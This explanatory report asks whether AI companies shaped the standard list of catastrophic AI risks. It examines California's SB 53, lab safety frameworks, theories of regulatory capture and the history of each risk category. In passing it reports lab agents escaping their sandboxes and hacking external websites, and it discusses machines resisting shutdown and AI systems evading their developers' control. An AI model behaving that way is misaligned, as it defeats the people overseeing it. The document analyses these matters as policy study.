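# Did the AI industry shape the list of catastrophic AI risks?

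## The standard list and three versions of the claim

Lawmakers and AI companies tend to name the same few catastrophes when they write rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. These are the use of AI to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users in ways people cannot readily stop. Some rule-writers add harmful manipulation, such as a covert campaign to sway an election. In this report, "the standard list" means this recurring set, and "frontier labs" means the companies that develop frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

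Critics argue that the frontier labs and their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, steered governments to this list. They say that talk of catastrophe makes the labs' products look powerful and leaves out the harms that companies cause by the way they design and sell AI. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and the loss of skills, makes a version of this argument. It traces current priorities in AI safety partly to corporate-led initiatives and to the hold that a few companies have over how people understand the subject. The accusation contains several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

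### The list in a law and in a company policy

California has one of the clearest legal versions. The governor signed *California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

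Most of these duties turn on the phrase "catastrophic risk", which has a threshold and a list. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, from a single incident. The list gives the things a frontier model must have been doing in that incident:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
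- evading the control of its developer or user.

Legislators also excluded some risks outright, including those from the federal government's lawful activity and from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws too, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, compares the three states. California is already planning to go further. The governor's November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), covers next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

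OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI sets three capability tiers for each category except manipulation, which has none yet, and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Anthropic says its equivalent document for SB 53 covers cyber offense, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control.

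The documents' category names match more closely than their definitions. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, whereas OpenAI's cyber category includes help that a model gives to human attackers. Such differences matter for anyone trying to show that one text was derived from another.

The list also leaves little room for new risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, and the frameworks concentrated on categories fixed in advance, with CBRN and cyber offense as the standard examples.

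### Capability risks and deployment harms

The standard list consists of capability risks, which are worries about what a model can do, either in the hands of a malicious user or on its own. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's second CBRN tier describes a model that gives a novice with only a basic technical background real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In both cases the company can test for the danger before release and before anyone has been hurt.

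Deployment harms follow from how a company designs, sells or uses a system. Long before today's chatbots, Facebook's platform let advertisers target housing ads by race. Foundation grantmakers who described the episode to researchers blamed enforcers who neither understood what was happening nor had the capacity to apply the old rules to it. Compulsive use is a newer worry, and *Brainrot* calls addiction one of two overlooked risks. A company can use a fairly ordinary model to build a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking for hours. The harm comes from what the company chooses to optimize the product for, which a test of whether the model can write malware will not detect.

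The line between the two kinds is blurry in places. Manipulation involves both, since a model's skill at persuasion is a capability while its effect on voters or customers depends heavily on who deploys it and how. OpenAI says monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. SB 53 expressly includes a model's deployment in its definition of catastrophic risk, but its threshold can exclude even very large deployment harms. Harm from compulsive chatbot use would normally build up over thousands of separate conversations rather than in a single incident, and a biased screening tool that shuts people out of flats or jobs causes neither physical injury nor property damage in the usual sense.

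### Capture and agenda-setting

Critics often call the result regulatory capture, but writers use that term for different things. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". Under that definition, nearly all successful lobbying is capture. A much narrower usage goes back to George Stigler's 1971 work and covers cases where established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out.

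Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, take a middle position that best suits this question. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and is caused by industry influence on policymakers. Lobbying for either weak or strict rules can qualify. Bad policy that governments write without industry influence is not capture. Nor is it capture when companies push for rules that serve the public well or supply technical knowledge that officials lack, and Wei and colleagues regard some of this participation as inevitable and desirable.

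Applied to the standard list, the test is more demanding than critics sometimes allow. If the list is a good one, proof that a lab suggested every item would not establish capture. Proof that the list leaves out serious harms would not establish it either, if officials chose the items for their own reasons. Whether the list serves the public interest is the harder part to settle, as Wei and colleagues admit, because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. Two readers could agree on every historical fact and still disagree about whether capture occurred, if one thinks engineered pandemics are by far the worst danger and the other thinks discrimination already does more damage.

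Agenda-setting is influence over which issues governments discuss at all. It was the channel of influence that experts named most often in interviews by Wei and colleagues, coming up in 15 of 17. The classic account is *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, which responded to a dispute about who ran American towns. Sociologists kept finding that a small elite did. Political scientists, above all Robert Dahl in his study of New Haven, looked at who got their way in particular decisions and found that power was spread widely. Bachrach and Baratz replied that studying decisions reveals only one face of power. A group also exercises power when it reinforces values and procedures that keep certain issues from coming up for decision. Where this works best, researchers have no decision to study.

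A citizens' commission in New Haven almost never opposed the mayor's proposals, which Dahl took as evidence that it had little power. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the record would look the same if the commission were so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to. Similarly, if no legislator ever suggests covering addictive design in a frontier AI law, the archive will contain no amendment, no vote and no angry letter from a trade association.

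But treating silence as evidence can lead to unjustified conclusions. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea of a "nondecision" fails to distinguish issues that someone covertly suppressed from issues that lost out to a general bias in the system, meaning established habits and rules that favour some subjects over others. He also thought that studying actual decisions could supply everything the idea required. His objection is a strong one when applied to the standard list. If a harm is missing, something kept it out, but linking its absence to industry requires a trace of company action, such as a meeting, a submission or a funded workshop.

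Bachrach and Baratz also noted that a dominant group may be unaware of its dominance because nobody has seriously challenged it. Intent and effect therefore need separate evidence. Researchers at a lab might sincerely fear engineered pandemics, bring them up with every minister they meet, and crowd out other subjects without wanting to. Another lab might try to distract a government but have no effect because the government had already made up its mind. Internal emails, strategy papers and testimony can provide evidence of intent. Effect is usually harder to establish, because it requires estimating what officials would have written had the lab stayed away.

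### Origination, selection and entrenchment

The boldest version of the claim is origination, the idea that the industry invented the categories. It is also the easiest to refute, because it is about who came first. A dated text on AI-enabled bioweapons or loss of control refutes it for that category if the text predates the labs' interest in the subject and its authors had no ties to the labs. The text has to be about AI, so a government report on bioterrorism in general would not count, and the authors' funding needs checking as well as their employer. Origination would be supported if the earliest description traced back to a lab and later government papers cited it or borrowed its terms. Each category needs its own search, because the worry about machines escaping control may have a different history from the worry about chatbots and pathogens.

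A weaker and more plausible version of the claim is selection, in which the industry invented none of the harms but narrowed a longer list to the ones it could accept. The best evidence is a sequence in the documents where a harm appears in a draft, companies oppose its inclusion on the record, and the next version drops it or makes it optional. If the harm disappeared before any company objected, or survived the objections, the case for selection fails for that harm. The case also fails if the officials' first draft was already short, although companies could have influenced the agenda before that draft was written. For this reason, a negative result is weaker evidence against selection than a positive result is for it.

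OpenAI's own policy is a small example of filtering. The first, beta version tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion from the tracked categories, on the grounds that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its problems needed solutions at the level of society. OpenAI narrowed its own list, but selection in the sense that matters for public policy requires that companies pushed for a government's list to be narrowed in the same way.

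The third version, entrenchment, is that company documents supplied the wording or structure that legislators then made binding. This could be true even if outsiders devised the categories and nobody removed any. To test it, one compares statutes with earlier company texts and looks for phrases or thresholds too specific to be coincidence. The dates are essential because companies also borrow from laws. OpenAI wrote its framework to comply with SB 53, and the framework uses the law's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion and its list of crimes, from murder to theft. Anthropic (2026), a set of proposals to governments from June of that year, recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. Without the dates, a reader comparing these documents might well conclude that California copied the companies.

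In SB 53's findings, the legislators wrote that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice. The statute makes that practice a duty but lets large developers define their own thresholds. The legislators also credited an expert working group and the governor's report on frontier AI. The practice came partly from outside the companies, since according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in 2023. The bill's passage also shows why the version of the claim matters. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying weakened the bill, but a dispute over safety and liability provisions is about how strict a law is and can leave its list of risks unchanged.

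### Rival explanations

Even a short list that suits the industry may have causes other than the industry's influence. Governments have their own security priorities, and officials who work on weapons proliferation and hostile hacking would probably ask about those first when a new technology arrives.

Ease of testing may also help explain which risks are on the list. A regulator can much more easily require a test of whether a model finds software flaws than a test of whether it weakens people's judgment over several years. OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly requires that a risk be measurable, and its harms immediate or impossible to remedy, before the company will track it. But the labs build many of the tests, so this explanation is not wholly independent of the industry.

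Finally, other laws may already cover the other harms, or may soon do so. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, noted that while some states were considering bills on frontier models, others were turning to companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making. On this view, a frontier law can be narrow because other laws deal with the other harms. The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone enforces those laws, and the housing advertisements show that rules can be in force for years while new technology is used to get around them.

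## Why critics say labs prefer to talk about catastrophe

Security priorities, ease of testing and other laws could produce a short list of risks without any help from industry. Critics suspect the industry played a part, because they think the labs gain from talk of catastrophe. They find it odd that a company would tell the public its own product might kill people, and they have looked for reasons.

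Critics have tried to explain why people at AI labs warn publicly about catastrophe. In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed it. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were gambling with people's lives. Another Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, then put the odds that AI kills all humans within a decade at 10%. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow the development of powerful models.

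Critics give four main explanations: the warnings advertise the product, shift the blame, draw attention away from what the companies are doing now, and bring in rules that shut out competitors. Articles on the subject often combine these explanations, but each motive would lead a lab to behave differently.

### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on a company's own promotional claims. Such critics accept that a product is enormously powerful but call it terrible instead of wonderful. Vinsel was complaining about critics, but the hosts of Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI, saying that new technologies could ruin us all, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something". A lab's chief executive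 who issues such a warning is both criticizing the product and selling it. In their book on AI hype, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly treat enthusiasts and doomsayers as two camps with the same exaggerated idea of what the technology can do.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, explained how this works in Undark after the 2023 statement. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote. An executive who says that AI could end human existence is also saying that his work is important. Few readers can do anything about the distant threat, but a business owner who hears how powerful the technology is may worry about falling behind rivals who adopt it first. A government may worry about falling behind China. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, mentions that the finance columnist Matt Levine often makes this point about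 Altman. Levine considers Altman's talk of a world-ending technology a very good sales pitch.

One objection to the theory that labs warn of catastrophe to advertise is that they have safer ways to do it. They can publish benchmark scores or let customers try the model, and neither invites calls for a ban. The theory also fits some risks on the standard list better than others. A lab can sell skill at finding software flaws, since customers who fear attackers will pay for the same skill in defence. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, the announcement served as both a warning and a product description. Few businesses want a model because it could help a novice make a pathogen, so a lab choosing risks for their sales appeal would have little use for that one, except as general proof of expertise.

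Timing is the critics' best circumstantial evidence. The Associated Press, in a story that ran as ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), reported that the companies treated Coxon's post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders, just when they needed fresh capital before going public. Anthropic sold shares to the public that November. But Altman said in September that a listing for OpenAI would be "ill-advised" at that point, which is hard to square with a campaign to excite investors. The warnings also came after agents built by leading labs had escaped their training environments and hacked into external websites in the preceding months, so the timing fits sincere alarm as well as a sales campaign.

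### Someone else to blame

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors had criticised large language models in the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". They objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, a research institute that Gebru founded. They wrote that AI is already doing harm, and that the cause is "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

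The critics' argument depends on who causes the harm in each description of a risk. With CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, it is usually a malicious user, and the company has merely supplied a tool that a criminal abused. With loss of control, it is the model. When a tenant-screening tool is biased or a chatbot keeps lonely people talking, there is no such third party, because the company chose the design and decided whom to sell it to.

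In 2024, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, applied the argument to military policy with Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West. They objected that policymakers' preoccupation with hypothetical AI-assisted bioweapons had crowded out discussion of armed forces that already use AI for surveillance and targeting. In this case the dangerous users are the AI companies' customers, and a rule against misuse by terrorists doesn't restrict sales to them. SB 53's exemption for the federal government's lawful activity gives this complaint some support.

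The blame argument is much weaker for loss of control. If a model evades its developer, there is no outside criminal to blame, and the obvious question is why the company built it. Coxon cited this risk when he accused his former employers of irresponsibility. SB 53 also puts its duties on developers, whether or not a malicious user was involved. Talk of a rogue model might still soften public anger by making an engineering failure sound like the act of an independent being. But a company that wanted to avoid legal responsibility would do better to talk about misuse by terrorists.

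### Changing the subject

Sarah Shoker once led OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a senior fellow at the Berkeley Risk & Security Lab. In September 2026 she told the Associated Press that the industry is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than subjects such as data centres' effect on the environment, mass surveillance, hacking incidents and the use of AI in warfare. She said people were talking about existential risk again while "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". Her example was military AI, which she said is already killing people.

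Calo had given an economic explanation three years earlier. He argued that AI systems that discriminate, make up facts or displace workers do damage now, and that fixing them takes staff and money, which shareholders dislike. He noted that the market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off privacy, security and ethics staff. Preventing extinction looked cheap by comparison, since he expected it to involve vague white papers, workshops with speculative philosophers and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. He answered the objection that society can worry about both by saying that money and attention are finite, and that the word "priority" appeared in the 2023 statement itself.

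Both companies responded to the Associated Press story. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. These replies address a charge of insincerity, but not Shoker's complaint, which was about the subjects the companies were leaving out.

Part of Calo's case is out of date. In 2023 he saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. By the summer of 2026 the labs' own agents were getting out of their sandboxes. Loss of control is now an awkward topic for changing the subject, since the hacking incidents on the Associated Press's list of neglected problems are also cases of AI systems escaping control. His estimate of the cost to companies is also dated, because they now face statutory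 duties in California and a pause in training costs far more than a workshop. Some critics still think too little is being asked of the industry. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposed remedies, which included continuing, employee-like access for outside evaluators and common safety standards among the top companies, "relatively toothless" and found no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

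Attention can also drift without any company pushing it. In a 2024 essay summarised in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel scolded progressive academics for denouncing the harms of technology in public and then studying the latest hyped invention, which hardly anyone uses yet and which has hurt no one. If scholars with no shares in AI companies prefer unusual dangers to mundane ones, part of the imbalance comes from ordinary curiosity and career habits. This doesn't show whether research money and legislators' time shifted, which would have to be measured.

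### Keeping rivals out

Regulatory capture, in the narrow sense that goes back to Stigler, is the most popular accusation against the labs, according to Scott Alexander, a blogger who defends their sincerity. If AI is dangerous, a government may decide that only a few large companies are fit to build it. Everyone else then faces a ban or costs they cannot afford, and the remaining companies can raise their prices.

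In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), Matt Stoller, who writes about monopoly, thinks the labs are probably unprofitable despite having raised hundreds of billions of dollars. They compete fiercely with one another and with cheaper Chinese open models, and OpenAI had just cut its prices. Meanwhile, he says, executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic" and were asking to set the rules themselves. A company in that position has much to gain from any rule that reduces competition. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti says fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. The two agree on the problem but not the remedy, since Stoller wants the public to govern the companies more firmly and Petti writes for a libertarian magazine.

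Many of the others who say this are investors or competitors. David Sacks, who dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist and co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. Marc Andreessen runs a venture capital firm that backs AI companies. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has accused large companies of using fear of extinction against open-source developers, also runs an investment fund. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, made similar accusations while he worked for Meta, which gave away its models' weights. He now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion.

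Heavy licensing would hurt nearly all of these people, so they have a financial reason to call the danger a racket. A financial interest doesn't make either them or the labs wrong, but a legislator who discounts Amodei's testimony because of his shares should also discount Sacks's. Stoller's version of the argument deserves more weight in this respect, since an opponent of monopoly gains nothing obvious from a market full of venture-backed start-ups.

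SB 53 is poor evidence for the theory, since its revenue and computing thresholds exempt nearly every small firm. A law designed to protect incumbents from newcomers would have put more of the burden on small firms.

### What each motive would lead a lab to do

A lab that talks about catastrophe mainly to advertise would want wide publicity and little regulation, because regulation adds costs without attracting customers. Altman's behaviour in 2023 fits this well. He signed the extinction statement and, as Calo pointed out, warned that OpenAI would leave the European Union if the rules there became too burdensome.

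A lab that wanted to shut out rivals would ask for strict and expensive rules, preferably a licence, and would oppose exemptions for small developers. In disputes over liability, a lab worried about blame might accept a duty to screen out malicious users but resist any law that let victims sue over its design choices. A lab that only wanted to change the subject would be happy with conferences, and would lose its enthusiasm for rules on catastrophe once they cost as much as the rules it had hoped to avoid.

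The motives would also lead companies to emphasise different risks. A company trying to restrict open models would have reason to emphasise bioweapons, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and a single malicious user may be enough to cause a disaster. Bioweapons would also suit a company worried about blame, and cyberattacks are the best advertisement. Loss of control is fairly good advertising, because a machine that outwits its makers sounds impressive, but it is a bad choice for a company that fears blame.

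A company can have several motives, and its policy staff may not share those of its sales department. But critics still have to commit to an explanation that a lab's behaviour could contradict. They haven't done so if they explain a lab's support for one bill as regulatory capture and its opposition to the next as proof that its warnings were only hype.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026) made the fullest case for the labs in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He sorted the critics' theories into hype, distraction from near-term harms, and regulatory capture, and called all of them clearly false. He did not include the blame argument, and his reply mostly doesn't address it.

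His first reason is that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for deep learning, both began warning the public about AI in 2023, Hinton after resigning from Google. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in equity to stay free to speak when he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause on leaving OpenAI in 2024.

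This shows that company promotion is not the only reason the fear exists. David Karpf, a media scholar, objects that nearly everyone in the AI safety community belongs to one movement, the Rationalists, whose members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. His objection is a fair reason to distrust a tally of opinions within the movement, but it is weak against a survey of conference authors. Neither side's evidence here addresses why governments listened to these experts more than to those who worry about surveillance.

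Alexander's second reason is that the leaders who now give these warnings were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies to promote. His first example is Amodei. On 27 October 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded, Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and joined a discussion of strategy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. The other participants were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student. MIRI (2014) published an edited 62-page transcript with a summary of the disagreements.

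The transcript is good evidence that Amodei took the subject seriously when he had nothing to sell. He suggested ways to make an AI less able to manipulate its users, such as keeping its stored internal state as small as possible. When Yudkowsky imagined an AI predicting that nanomachines would destroy the earth whether or not its makers switched it off, Amodei said they should still switch it off.

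But Amodei spent most of the discussion arguing against Yudkowsky, who described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and ends up covering the universe with smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt thought that kind of failure implausible. Amodei suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would fail because of their own mistakes about the world before they became a threat, and that making an AI safe might go together with making it work properly. He also said that part of the debate was whether "friendly AI", MIRI's name for the problem, was valuable as a separate field. These views are quite different from those in an essay saying that AI models could soon be capable of taking over the entire internet. Alexander has shown that Amodei's interest was early and sincere, but "exact same warnings" is too strong for 2013.

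Two passages in MIRI's transcript, neither of which Alexander discusses, bear more directly on the standard list. In one, Yudkowsky recalled helping the philosopher Nick Bostrom with a chapter on machine ethics. He struggled to find an example of a present-day problem and came up with a bank whose opaque software rejected loan applicants with black names. Something like it then happened. Amodei said this did not surprise him, and Yudkowsky called the case "extremely crude and basic". Yudkowsky found the problems of contemporary machine ethics neither interesting nor complicated. At least one founder of the field therefore ranked machines escaping control far above discrimination years before frontier labs had any commercial reason to prefer that order. The passage is evidence against the theory that companies invented the ranking to protect themselves. It also supports critics who say that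 the people now advising governments already ranked deployment harms near the bottom when they took on that role.

In the other passage, the group discussed which dangers politicians can grasp. Yudkowsky thought governments could understand a warning about engineered viruses but not one about AI. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that it is not hard to get powerful people's support by saying a technology has military or national security implications. Amodei added that officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been more worried about biotechnology than he thought justified. The participants could see that governments respond to some fears more readily than others, but they were thinking about how to persuade rather than how to profit.

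Alexander also cites a 2017 podcast interview with Amodei, who was by then working on safety at OpenAI. Amodei hoped that organisations building AI could cooperate, and Alexander describes his fear of an arms race in which companies neglected safety. Alexander also quotes a *New Yorker* account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired that year as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed to executives that OpenAI might build a coalition of labs to avert a catastrophic race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept returning to how to raise more money. If Hedley's recollection is accurate, Brockman apparently did not see warnings of catastrophe as a way to market OpenAI in 2017.

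The third reason is that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. The reaction in September 2026 partly supports him. Coxon's thread drew more than 110 million views, and many readers concluded that if insiders were this frightened, the industry should be slowed or shut down. Karpf, who distrusts the insiders, still told his readers to treat the warnings as another argument for halting the construction of data centres. A sensible marketing department would not have planned this reaction. But the warnings carried little legal risk in the United States at the time, because Trump was calling the talk of danger to humanity a hoax and showed little interest in regulating.

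### Sincerity and usefulness

Alexander argues against the idea of a conspiracy, which the more careful critics do not allege. Calo wrote that most signatories of the 2023 statement were genuinely concerned. Karpf says that the people at the labs "do believe what they are saying", and calls the marketing value of their warnings a byproduct. Proof that Amodei was worried in 2013 does little to rebut Calo and Karpf, because they already accept that such concern is generally sincere. Of the writers here, Stoller comes closest to alleging a plan.

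Sincerity can explain why a person holds a belief, but not why that person rather than another ends up addressing the Security Council. Among thousands of researchers with honest worries, those whose worries suit an employer, an investor or a defence ministry are more likely to get funding and invitations. Nobody needs to lie for this to happen. Andreessen, borrowing an old parable about the prohibition of alcohol, calls the sincere campaigners "Baptists" and those who profit from the resulting law "bootleggers". The parable applies equally well to his own side, where honest enthusiasts for open technology and investors in start-ups want the same freedom from rules.

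Karpf thinks members of the Rationalist movement believe they are exceptionally clear thinkers, and therefore want the industry to govern itself, or at least to reach agreements that governments then adopt. A company that merely disliked outside interference would ask for the same thing, so an observer cannot infer the motive from the request alone.

A belief is also not false just because it is useful to a company. OpenAI may gain customers by announcing that Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and it is true that Astra can. A company's motive is a reason to check its claims against evidence from people who do not share that motive, but after that check the motive is no longer relevant to whether the claims are true.

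To learn whether a belief's usefulness helped it spread, one would have to compare worries that people at the labs held equally sincerely and see which spread. The best example comes from Alexander's own account. In 2017 Amodei wanted a coalition of labs because he feared a race, and he led a faction at OpenAI that put safety first. Brockman led another that put the business first, and Alexander reports that Brockman usually won. If that is right, people who sincerely feared catastrophe had trouble getting their way inside a lab when they asked the company to give something up.

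## Where the categories came from

The claim that the AI industry originated the categories depends on where the people who argued about catastrophe inside OpenAI in 2017 got the idea. The categories have separate histories, and the labs became involved late in most of them.

### Loss of control

Alan Turing told listeners in Manchester in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in the journal *Science* about machines that nobody can interfere with once they have started. He wrote that their makers had better be sure the purpose they give the machines is the one they really want.

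I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, gave the argument its modern form in 1965. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good worked at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the publicly funded Atlas Computer Laboratory. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine soon.

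Nick Bostrom turned the idea into an academic subject at Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 2012–2013 survey of four groups of experts. The respondents expected superintelligence within 30 years of machines reaching roughly human ability, and put the chance that this would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three. One group came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, so the sample leaned towards people who already took the prospect seriously. Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded.

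Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, made a version of the argument that does not depend on an intelligence explosion. A machine with a fixed goal, even one as simple as fetching coffee, has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *Human Compatible* (2019) Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. If a person reached for the switch, such a machine would learn something about what that person wants, and would have a reason to let them turn it off.

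Governments were discussing loss of control of AI before the public had heard of ChatGPT. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the Obama White House concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. The British government, by contrast, said in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously. So the AI industry did not originate the loss-of-control category. But the American report weakens the view that the category succeeded because of its long history, since the idea was already fifty years old in 2016 and officials still set it aside.

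### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Governments grouped nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together long before anyone linked them to AI. They opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to keep all three kinds of weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Malicious outsiders, who appear in the standard list of AI risks, were therefore already a familiar concern in arms control.

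Officials then added new technologies to this frame one at a time. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, listed genome editing under weapons of mass destruction in his annual threat assessment of February 2016. Two years later the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a report funded by the Department of Defense. Its committee proposed ranking possible misuses by how usable the technology was, how well the result would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and what could limit the damage. Labs now ask much the same questions about their models. Because the report was about synthetic biology, it is a precursor of the AI category rather than its first example.

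The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the Swedish parliament set up in 1966, came closer in March 2019 with *BIO PLUS X*, in which Kolja Brockmann, Sibylle Bauer and Vincent Boulanin examined how AI, robotics and 3D printing might weaken controls on biological weapons. In 2020 John O'Brien and Cassidy Nelson assessed the combined risks of AI and biotechnology in the journal *Health Security*. Nelson worked at Bostrom's institute, so by then some people had begun to work in both the arms-control and superintelligence traditions.

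The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, offers mixed evidence of industry influence. Its final report of March 2021 named five threats: information operations, the harvesting of data on individuals, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems themselves, and AI-enabled biotechnology, including engineered pathogens. It was one of the first official documents to list pathogens alongside cyberattacks as leading dangers of AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its fifteen members included people from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. None came from OpenAI, but Microsoft had invested in it and Google owned DeepMind. The industry therefore had a part in writing the list, but anyone who argues that it shaped the list to suit itself would have to explain why two of the threats, data harvesting and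 information operations, touched its own business.

The paper that did most to make the danger seem concrete came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery firm in North Carolina. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had invited the firm to a conference on new technology. While preparing for it, the firm's scientists found that their software for designing safe medicines could also propose poisons. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the firm published a warning in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, with co-authors from the Swiss laboratory and King's College London. Policy papers have used the case ever since. The firm had no chatbot to promote, and the discovery was, if anything, embarrassing for it.

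All these writers had in mind trained people with better tools, such as a chemist or the staff of a state programme. The fear that a chatbot will guide a novice is newer, and the labs were among the first to publish on it. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited outside experts to test whether it could help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and described the results in the accompanying safety document. This is the closest the labs came to originating a category on the list, because although the category was old, they described a new way for the harm to come about. They could also measure this new risk, which outsiders could not easily do without them.

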